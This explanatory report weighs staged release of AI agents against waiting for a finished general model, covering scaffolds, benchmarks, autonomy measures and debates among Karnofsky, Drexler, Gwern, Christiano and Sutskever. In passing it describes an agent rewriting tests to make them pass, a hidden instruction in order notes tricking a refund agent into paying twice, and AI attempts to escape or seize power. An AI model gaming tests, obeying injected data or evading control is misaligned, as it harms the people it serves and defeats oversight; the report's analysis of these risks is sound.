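# Releasing AI agents in stages or waiting for a finished general model

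## The question and the words it depends on

Large language models are programs that developers train on text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first offered them to the public mainly as chatbots, and have since been turning them into agents, which run software, search the web and carry out long tasks with little human direction. The companies could release agents in stages, giving each release somewhat more power to act and learning from what happens. Or they could finish a general system that can do most human intellectual work before letting it act in the world. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, has announced that it will release no products until it has built superintelligence.

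The choice affects how much people learn from the failures of weak agents before strong ones exist. Working out which path the industry is on requires care with the words "agent" and "release", which people use to mean several different things.

### One bug, fixed two ways

A programmer's software fails an automatic test, a short program that checks whether another program gives the right output. She pastes the error message and the code she suspects into a chatbot, and the model writes a correction. She copies it into the file and runs the test again. If the test still fails, she pastes in the new error. The model only produces text, and she makes every change to the software herself.

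An agent does the same job in a loop. The programmer gives it a goal and access to a command line. The model writes a command, such as one to search the files for the function that failed. Software around the model runs the command and feeds the output back as new text, and the model writes the next command. It opens a file, edits it, runs the test and reads the result, continuing until the test passes or it reaches a limit on steps or cost. The scaffold is the surrounding software that gives the model its tools, memory and repeated turns. The model inside may be the same one that powered the chatbot.

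In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how much a scaffold adds to a model's performance on SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python code repositories. In the question-and-answer condition, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, received likely files from a search program and had to write a correction in one go. It solved 1.31% of the tasks this way and 12.47% inside the SWE-agent scaffold. The model and the percentages are long out of date, but nobody retrained GPT-4 Turbo between the two conditions, so the gain came from the scaffold.

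The loop alone doesn't explain all of the improvement. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% in a single response, 11% with an ordinary command line, and 18% with commands that Yang and colleagues designed for language models, such as an editor that rejects changes containing syntax errors. On the full set, the average cost per solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

Some systems fall in between. Suppose the programmer writes a script that runs the test, sends the error to the model, pastes the reply into the file and repeats this up to five times. This system has tools and runs in a loop without a human, but the script fixes the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such a system a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use.

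### Agency as a matter of degree

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, which arguably includes a thermostat. A much stricter definition, by Shavit and colleagues in 2023, requires that the system's actions keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

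Goal-directed agency is the useful notion for a question about release strategy. It is a system's capacity to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and reacting to their results. An agent in this sense is a language model that can use tools in a loop with limited human direction. This kind of agency comes in degrees and has at least four parts that a developer can adjust separately.

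One is the length of the task. Researchers often measure it by the time a skilled human would need, which can differ a lot from the time the model spends working. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work without human intervention lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, because METR's measures how hard the task is and Anthropic's measures how long the agent ran.

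Permissions are a separate matter. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, includes instructions that let the model change source code but not the tests, presumably because rewriting a failing test is the quickest way to make it pass. The prompt doesn't enforce this rule, so the agent can still alter the tests unless the scaffold also locks those files.

Agents also differ in how freely they act without supervision. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have switched from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. The developer sets the default, but how freely the product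 acts also depends heavily on its users. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring a scaffold's code for impact and oversight, so that an assessor would not have to rely on running the agent.

The last part is the choice of sub-goals. A prompt in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) gives a coding agent numbered phases: restate the problem, get the tests running, write a script that reproduces the fault, make a small change, and revise until all tests pass. A human chose those sub-goals. If the prompt is only "fix this", the model has to choose them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, cites Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. By that standard, the short prompt leaves the model more autonomy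 than the detailed one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on a similar list of properties. Their "autonomy" is action without outside control, "efficacy" is causal effect on the world, and "goal complexity" covers long plans and sub-goals. They add generality, the range of tasks a system can handle.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
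| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These grades are two authors' judgements on a coarse scale. Still, the driverless car scores above both language models on autonomy and below both on generality, while the two language models tie on generality and differ on everything else. Agency and generality can therefore vary separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as a component of agency, which suits their purpose (regulation) but not this report's. If a system had to be general to be fully an agent, it would make little sense to ask whether developers supply agency or generality first.

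They also point out that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. So an announcement that a company has "released a model" doesn't specify how much agency it has released.

### Training, internal use and public release

"When will companies release agents?" conflates three events: a developer trains agency into a model, its staff use the model, and the public gets it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

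Developers make models agentic largely through reinforcement learning on tasks. A model might attempt thousands of bug fixes, for example, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A company can start or stop this training without changing its products. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused such training for two weeks in August 2026 on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

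Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff, often before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff had limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company saw failures that its tests had missed, withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, its name for releasing successive systems so that the company and society learn from each. But a passage from OpenAI's principles, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, describes letting "the world" experience better capabilities step by step, and in this case only the company had the system.

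Staged release means widening a system's abilities, permissions or users in steps, with a decision between steps. A company that ships a stronger agent every month, whatever happened with the last one, is not releasing in stages, because it makes no such decision. Gated access means release to selected users only, or with some abilities switched off for everyone else. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, with the US government approving customers one by one.

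A company can easily be gradual on one of these and abrupt on another. Suppose a developer gives a model most of its agency in a single large training run, lets staff use it for half a year, and then opens it to the public feature by feature. Users would see a staged release. Suppose another developer trains five models, each a little better at long tasks than the one before, tries all of them in-house, and publishes only the fifth. The public would see a large jump, though the developer had moved in small steps.

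How quickly agents come to work more independently depends on users as well as on releases. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The evidence covers only the very longest sessions in one product, but it suggests that use may change gradually even when a release is abrupt.

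### Why "finished" is hard to define

A finished general model is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and definitions differ on how much a system must do and how well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale puts success in the majority of human cognitive domains at level 4 and in all of them at level 5. They also describe a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades how well a system performs across most tasks. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A company could call its model finished at any of these levels, which might be reached years apart.

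According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, nobody could complete AGI first and add agency afterwards, because a system without agency would not qualify. Waiting would then have to mean waiting to *use* or *release* the system, since the developer would already have trained it to have agency.

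The company also judges its own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026, but others may well dispute the label. A system also keeps changing after training ends, since a new scaffold or tool can make it a considerably stronger agent. A finished general model can be defined only as a system that its developer regards as able to do most human cognitive work, and there is no agreed test for one.

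### How to tell the two strategies apart

Outsiders cannot measure whether a model is "finished", so the practical test is to compare how complete a developer says its system is with how much agency the developer is already supplying. Each of the three events needs a separate comparison.

| | Counts for stages | Counts for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Successive models train on longer and more open-ended tasks | General ability grows for several generations before training on tasks begins |
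| Internal use | Staff access widens in steps and narrows after failures | Staff use the model only to answer questions until the developer judges it complete |
| Public release | Users get limited agents while the developer still calls its system unfinished | Users get a chatbot or nothing, then a capable agent with broad permissions |

Neither a delay nor gated access settles whether a company is releasing in stages or waiting. OpenAI says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. That is a pause between stages, and it would count as waiting only if OpenAI had held the model back for not being general enough. The GPT-5.6 preview, which had gated access, was a real stage if trouble among the first customers could have stopped the wider release, and Altman made that release conditional on things going smoothly. But he also wrote that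 government approval of customers was "not our preferred long term model", so the episode is weak evidence about what OpenAI would choose on its own.

A more serious difficulty is that weak agents may be all a company has. If developers released weak agents in 2023 and better ones later, they may have been following a policy of small steps, or they may have just shipped whatever worked. The sequence of products looks the same either way. Evidence of a deliberate strategy would have to include signs of restraint, such as a company keeping a stronger agent in-house while it released a weaker one, or widening an agent's permissions only after studying how people had used the narrower ones.

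No single kind of evidence can answer the whole question. Theoretical arguments can explain why one order would be easier or safer, but companies may do something else. Public statements reveal what someone intended at the time, though later conduct may not match. The record of releases is good evidence of what the public got, but it reveals little about what happened before release. Capability measurements show what agents can do under test conditions, and forecasts extend those trends using assumptions that may be wrong. Studies and incidents involving agents are evidence about the transfer of lessons, meaning how much the failures of one system teach about preventing those of a stronger one. If little transfers, the safety case for staged release is much weaker, even if every company practises it.

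Training and internal use are the stages that outsiders see least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments and the public lack basic visibility into internal deployment, and that legal duties attach mainly when a company releases a system externally. The wording of the law may be less of an obstacle to oversight than how it is applied. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release.

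ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, access to material such as unreleased models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information from them. Until the assessors publish, much of what outsiders know about how OpenAI trains its agents and uses them in-house comes from OpenAI.

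## Arguments about which comes first, general ability or agency

Most of the theory on this question is older than useful language-model agents. It is mainly about whether a very capable AI would have to be an agent, but the answers also bear on which comes first. If general intelligence works well without agency, developers could finish a general reasoner and decide later whether to let it act. But if acting helps a system learn, or if turning a reasoner into an agent takes little work, the two may arrive together.

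### The case for a reasoner first

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superintelligent agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the relevant part. He defines a tool as a system that calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then explains the result to a human, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore.

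Karnofsky's argument depends on two premises. The first is that practically all software to date can run as a tool, even when it does its job better than people. The second is that intelligence always involves considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out, though he held this without much confidence. If so, programmers could build the first two steps and leave out the execution. He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work.

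Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also expected general ability to come before agency, but for different reasons. He argued that people want AI to do tasks that have a natural end, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft. Developing AI is itself a collection of such tasks. As companies automate more of them, AI research speeds up without any single system rewriting itself. In his view, the ability to produce a new service on demand amounts to general intelligence. An agent with open-ended goals would add little practical value, so Drexler expected such agents to "follow rather than lead" the use of superintelligent services.

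Drexler's services can themselves be agents. He describes self-driving cars as agents, and in Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, reinforcement-learning agents count as services if they work in separate episodes. A coding agent that fixes one bug and stops therefore fits Drexler's forecast quite well. He expected the general, self-directed agent to come late, and he thought people would probably build that too unless someone prevented it, because so many want to.

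Large language models provided a new argument for the reasoner-first view. They learn to predict text about subjects as different as law, chemistry and cooking without any experience of acting. In the early 2020s, the systems that had learned by acting were mostly good at particular games. Some AI safety writers concluded that prediction would produce a general reasoner well before anyone had a general agent. They also expected that it would be hard to resist giving the reasoner tools and tasks, because the commercial rewards would be enormous.

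One objection is that a system cannot learn cause and effect just by watching. Judea Pearl's work on causation supports only the weaker claim that passive data can reveal some causal effects, but not without assumptions about what influences what. Text also contains the results of other people's experiments, so a language model has more evidence about causes than an ordinary passive observer. The objection is more plausible for new fields, where nobody has run the experiments yet.

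The later paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes deliberately building a non-agentic "Scientist AI", partly because nobody knows how to set an agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour. This is advice, and companies could find it convincing without following it. Karnofsky and Drexler also thought that tools and services were safer, but they made a prediction as well, which depends on what developers have reason to want.

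### Why tools might turn into agents

Karnofsky had already heard the objection that someone would build an agent to outrace everyone else. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do that would also ignore any theory of safe design, so the remedy was security against reckless people. This may be right about safety, but it concedes much of the argument about which comes first. Readers of the repost pointed out that whoever has the technology for a general tool also has the technology for a general agent, and that people already bought agents, such as cleaning robots.

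The pseudonymous essayist Gwern developed this into two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The economic argument is that a human who approves every action becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose an AI works on a job for 54 minutes and a person checks it for 6. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 11.4 minutes, and more than half of that is checking. As long as the check takes 6 minutes, the job can never run more than ten times faster than it did at first, however fast the AI gets. So the faster the AI becomes, the more time the human check adds relative to the AI's own work.

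The human may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

The strength of this pressure depends on the job. Drexler agrees that competition pushes people to hand over tactical control, where reaction time matters. He thinks the incentive is weak for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate advice before following it. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), a reply to Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", Richard Ngo doubts that the distinction will last. He argues that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic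 advice, the company has no reason to keep them. The approval figures from Claude Code fit Gwern's side so far, since experienced users approve actions automatically in over 40% of sessions. But those users are mostly working on software, where mistakes tend to be easy to undo, so the figures are weak evidence about strategic decisions.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its actions can also choose what to study, how long to compute and when to look something up. His short proof is that an agent can always decline to act and behave like a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

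Even with that assumption, the proof compares the best possible systems of each kind, so it doesn't show which kind people will manage to build first. Gwern says that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and that the agents he describes are harder to implement and may need far more computation to train. His example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began as a tool. It first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. He also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine more closely, which is a long way from pursuing a goal over many steps.

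Ngo also argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts that separate services could handle. Writing an essay about someone's theory, for instance, requires keeping the whole theory in mind and revising it along the way. Most tasks also draw on the same mental faculties, so a single system that has them all should be more efficient than many specialized ones. He still thought it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before any single superhuman system existed.

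### The loop that turns a reasoner into an agent

A third position is that the argument over tools and agents concerns a very small piece of software. Here is a minimal agent, in simplified code:

```
history = instructions + goal
repeat:
    reply   = model(history)
    command = the command written in reply
    if command means "finished": stop
    result  = run(command)
    history = history + reply + result
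```

The program runs the same loop as the bug-fixing agent and keeps the goal, the replies and the results in one growing text. The model has no memory between calls and does nothing while it waits, so the text serves as its memory. The goal persists because it stays at the top of the text.

If the program showed each command to a human instead of running it, it would be Karnofsky's tool. Real agents are not much longer. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), the core of mini-swe-agent, a stripped-down coding agent, is about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is the command line, and it reads commands from the model's ordinary text, so the model doesn't need a special feature for calling tools.

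According to the argument from the loop, a strong general reasoner can answer the question "given this goal and everything that has happened so far, what should be done next?" about as well as it answers other questions. Someone will write the hundred lines of code that ask it this question in a loop and carry out its answers. So a strong agent will arrive on the same day as the reasoner, or very soon after, and there will be no separate stage at which developers could stop.

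The premise that a strong reasoner must be good at choosing next actions is less secure than the premise that someone will write the loop that runs a model as an agent. It is true by definition if "strong reasoner" means a system that is good at every kind of question, including what to do next. But a model can know a great deal about software and still be poor at deciding whether to open another file, rerun a test or give up on an approach. A model trained on text sees relatively few examples of such decisions, because people publish finished programs far more often than the wrong turns that led to them.

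Small weaknesses also accumulate. If a task needs n steps in a row, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is p^n. A model that is right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed, but it explains how a model can give good single answers and still fail inside a loop.

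### Agency overhang and the possibility of a sudden jump

If the gap consists of a few missing skills, closing it could have large effects. This is the worry behind agency overhang, the general ability a model already has that no one has yet turned into effective action. On this view, language models already contain enough knowledge to do much more than they do now, but poor memory and planning limit them. Fixing those weaknesses would make the existing knowledge usable all at once.

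In *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, Herd (2025) describes a system in which a language model might produce the "thoughts" while other components store memories, make plans and monitor the system's own thinking. Herd believes this route to AGI needs no breakthroughs and puts its probability at maybe 60%. Early agents could also consult forecasting and planning models that developers had built as tools, and so might skip the stage at which an agent is clumsy and poorly informed.

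Whether the gains would be abrupt depends on why agents fail. In the p^n model, an agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Suppose nine-tenths of those mistakes come from forgetting earlier events. A memory component that prevented them would cut the error rate to 0.1% and raise the task length to 693 steps, with no change to the model's knowledge. If forgetting causes only a tenth of the mistakes, the same component would raise the length from 69 steps to 77, and nobody would notice a jump. The overhang argument therefore holds only if one or two missing components account for most failures. If failures have dozens of causes, developers will remove them one at a time and progress will look gradual.

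Agency could come before some parts of general ability. A commenter on Herd's post suggests that an agent that uses tools reliably but has no important new ideas might be able to continue AI research using established methods, and eventually build successors with the abilities it lacks. The commenter adds that human-led research might still be faster if the agent's lack of ideas cancelled out its speed advantage.

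### How developers gave language models agency

Developers added agency to models in several layers, which overlapped somewhat in time. The arguments above did not cover how to do this.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, came first. It gives the model broad knowledge and the ability to imitate people who have goals, including planners and detectives in stories, but does not reward it for completing tasks. A purely pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text.

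In instruction tuning, developers trained the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers was better. This produced a chatbot that does what the user asks, usually in a single reply. Developers then taught models to write requests for tools, such as a web search, in a fixed format that software can recognise and carry out.

Scaffolds put these abilities into a loop. The best-known early one was AutoGPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023 that prompted GPT-4 to break a user's goal into sub-goals and pursue them with web searches and files. It attracted a great deal of attention but achieved little, and users commonly found that it repeated the same searches, lost track of what it had already done, or kept planning without finishing anything.

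AutoGPT had several of the problems already described. Its developers had added a loop to a model trained mainly for conversation. The model could consider only a limited amount of text at once, so earlier results dropped out of its context during a long job, and the notes the scaffold saved were a poor substitute. A goal such as "research this market" also has no test that shows when the work is done or which step went wrong. SWE-agent worked in a field with clear error messages and had specially designed commands, but it still failed on most of its tasks.

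The later step was reinforcement learning on tasks, which began producing capable tool-using models around late 2024. In a simple version, the model tries to fix the same bug eight times, and an automatic test scores each success 1 and each failure 0. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, in proportion to how far they scored above the average (0.75), and the choices in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to how far they scored below it (0.25). Over many thousands of tasks, the model learns habits that rarely appear in text, such as checking whether a command worked before moving on.

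With this method, a model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail, because every score then equals the average. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while one that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 83% chance. Developers can start with easier tasks or give points for partial progress. But a model usually needs a fair amount of general ability before training can make it a good agent, which is a reason to expect general ability to come first.

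A commenter on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* (2023) doubted that agents would mainly work by splitting tasks into human-readable steps, and expected reinforcement learning in complicated environments to build agency into the model.

Later results from simple loops fit that forecast. SWE-bench now compares language models by running each in mini-swe-agent, a loop of about 100 lines that gives the model only a command line. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified this way. That figure isn't directly comparable with SWE-agent's 12.47%, because the Verified set contains 500 tasks that people had checked and found solvable. The tasks come from public code, so newer models may also have seen some of the solutions in training. Even so, a simple loop now solves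 most of the tasks in a kind of work where SWE-agent's much more careful scaffold mostly failed. The improvement must have come largely from the models, though the scores can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better pretraining.

### Which premises the history supports

The reasoner-first view was right about the early order, in that models had broad knowledge for several years before they could complete long tasks, much as AlphaGo learned to imitate human players before it practised against itself. But developers added agency before the reasoner was finished, starting task training on models that few people would have called general. The same kind of training, applied to problems with checkable answers, made models better at mathematics as well as at using tools. Since then, reasoning and agency have largely improved together.

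Karnofsky was right that execution is still optional when a model is used, because the same model can run as a chatbot or in a scaffold that asks before every command. His description of the system's internals was less accurate, since a language model doesn't produce a list of possible actions with a readable score for each and may write a command without showing any alternatives. Developers also can't leave out execution during reinforcement learning on tool use, because the model has to act, at least in a closed test environment, for them to see whether it succeeded, so a company that sells the finished model as a tool has still trained it as an agent.

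Drexler's record is mixed. Matthew Barnett, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), points out that Drexler neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Barnett had read the report as describing a separate model, trained from scratch, for each task in the economy. Foundation models are closer to Ngo's expectation that shared faculties would end up in one system. But much of what companies sell as agents does bounded jobs for a customer, as Drexler predicted. Nobody knows yet whether firms will hand over strategic decisions, because AI advice isn't clearly better than their own judgment for most of those decisions.

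Gwern's economic argument fits what developers did, since they added tools and loops about as soon as models could use them at all. It is hard to say how much competition drove this, because no leading developer stayed with plain chatbots, so there is no comparison. A modest form of his claim about intelligence has support, because practice with rewards did improve reasoning. But that practice included mathematics problems that a model can solve using only its own text, so the results don't show that a system must act in the world to become highly intelligent.

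The loop argument was right about the code, but it was made before models were good enough at choosing the next action. GPT-4 in a loop was an agent in 2023, though not a very good one. The argument gets stronger as models improve at this, and it is already close to true for many programming tasks.

A small agency overhang certainly exists. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score more than ninefold without changing the model, so the model already had ability that the earlier set-up didn't use. Much less overhang seems to remain for newer models on the same kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified in the minimal loop, compared with about 70% in Anthropic's own unpublished scaffold. But the overhang argument predicts the largest gains on work like running a project for a month, which takes much more memory than fixing a bug. A fair test would be to add a new memory or planning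 component to an unchanged model and see whether performance improves several-fold across many kinds of long task.

The history doesn't show whether a system could become fully general without any training in agency. Leading developers stopped testing this when they adopted reinforcement learning on tool use, which they did for practical reasons, before anyone knew how far prediction and reasoning alone would go. Someone who built a Scientist AI would be testing it again, probably with much less money than the companies that train agents.

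## Arguments for releasing agents in steps and for waiting

The main argument for releasing agents in steps is that people can learn from weak agents in time to make strong ones safer. Some arguments for waiting are about money and competition, and others are about whether those lessons would still apply to a system strong enough to do irreversible harm.

### Finding failures while they are small

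In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes an engineering argument for releasing AI in steps. He couldn't think of another field where people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. Patel attributes this mostly to people using these systems, noticing what went wrong and correcting it. He sees no reason why superintelligence would be different, especially since nobody knows yet what people will do with it.

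Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to $50, and a customer discovers that a sentence hidden in the order notes makes the agent pay twice. The shop loses a few hundred dollars, and the developer learns that its agent obeys instructions hidden in data. The developer can work on this flaw before anyone lets a later version sign contracts worth millions. Its own testers might never have found the trick, because they had no refunds to gain from it.

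The comparison with aircraft and Linux has limits. A repair to Linux stays in the code until someone changes it, whereas a developer that trains a new model has to check whether the old correction still works. After a crash, investigators can examine the wreckage while airlines ground other aircraft of the same type. So Patel's examples are good evidence about failures that society can survive and that look similar from one version to the next, such as leaked data and deleted files, but not about a successful attempt to seize power.

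Developers can also learn the wrong thing from a failure. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* criticises training on human ratings because people systematically overlook some problems, so the training favours behaviour whose faults they miss. It says one of the likelier ways for things to go wrong is that a company sees a problem, tries to train it away, and only makes it harder to notice. In the refund example, the developer might train the agent on every known trick until it passes all the tests, but a customer who uses new wording could still get paid twice.

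This objection applies at least as much to a company that waits, since it will also train against its own tests and will have fewer outsiders to find problems it didn't expect. Keeping some tests out of training helps in both cases. A developer could also let several thousand outside researchers attack an agent before its public release, which would reveal many of these problems with less risk of misuse.

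### Giving people and institutions time

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. He said the world needs to see powerful AI because there is no other way to "communicate the AI". In his view, someone can read an essay about what AI will do and carry on as before, but watching an AI do those things is completely different. He compared this to young people discussing old age, who can try to imagine being frail but soon go back to lives in which they aren't. He thinks most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either.

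Sutskever also predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would collaborate on it, and governments and the public would want to do something. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026 fits the first prediction, although one company's pause isn't much evidence about an industry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that visible failures will have this effect. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, predicts that people will get used to such failures, that AIs trying a little harder to escape won't be news, and that by the time an attempt works it will be too late to react. The page also argues that a clear AI disaster probably won't involve superintelligence, because an AI capable of killing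 everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which also treats building superintelligence now as reckless, says that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because the harms from current systems are so unlike those it predicts from future ones. If so, an accident with a weak agent may only convince the public that weak agents are unreliable.

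Both sides could be right, because people may react strongly the first time they see an AI do something new and hardly at all to the tenth small failure. That would be a reason to release agents in fewer, larger steps that people would notice, although larger steps also make each failure worse.

Institutions may have time to adapt even if developers don't plan for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did, particularly in tasks where mistakes are costly. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that some companies are not cautious at all. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for hours and then went offline briefly. When it came back, millions of users still trusted it with factual questions.

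The social network example doesn't refute the claim about serious mistakes, because a mistake there usually does less harm than one in a hospital. But one careless company may be enough to cause a harm that spreads, such as a computer worm. Slow adoption also makes the developer's choice less important, because banks and hospitals would introduce agents in steps even after an abrupt release. If adoption is fast, agents may be introduced in steps only if the developer releases them that way.

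### Using up an overhang

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason in 2023 for developing agents early. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, a small extra investment could make AI much more capable, and somebody would eventually make that investment. Christiano thought it might be better to make these easy improvements while the underlying models were still weak.

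Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it down by about half a day later, when fewer easy improvements remained, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also thought time would be worth more later, because researchers could study dangerous behaviour in systems that really had it. If a later day is worth twice as much, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. The overhang argument therefore left him ambivalent. He leaned slightly towards thinking that better agents were good for safety, but he would have hesitated to speed them up for that reason.

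He decided partly because the agents of 2023 worked in steps a human could read and judge. This reason is weaker now that reinforcement learning builds much of the agency into the model itself.

The overhang argument also depends on developers neglecting agents. Sutskever mentioned claims made on social media that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. This is hearsay, but developers plainly don't neglect agents any more, so one more release probably uses up very little of the overhang. The argument could apply again to a neglected component, such as long-term memory. Even then, a company could use up the overhang by building better agents in-house, although the public and governments would learn much less than from a release.

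### Staying out of the market

Sutskever also gave Patel the case for waiting. A company that sells products has to take part in what he calls a "rat race", which forces it to make difficult trade-offs. For example, if testers find a flaw a week before a launch and a rival has just released something similar, the company loses customers by delaying, while a company with nothing to sell can keep working on the flaw.

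A company that waits can also put more of its resources into research. According to Sutskever, other companies use much of their computing power to run models for customers, and they need engineers, salespeople and researchers for product features. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, while Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever replied that the larger companies split their effort among many projects. That may be so, but a company without revenue needs to be considerably more efficient to keep up.

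Companies that wait also face pressure. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* jokes that investors can judge a company by its revenue only once it has some, and that until then they pay for talented researchers, though this eventually starts to look a little suspicious. Sutskever said his company might change its plan because superintelligence could take a long time and because there is value in having the most powerful AI out in the world.

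Revenue from agents may also push rival developers to move faster, because it funds stronger agents and shows investors that the market exists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, which leaves room for far more investment than companies have attracted so far. It also argues that competition between companies and countries favours AI systems with more agency.

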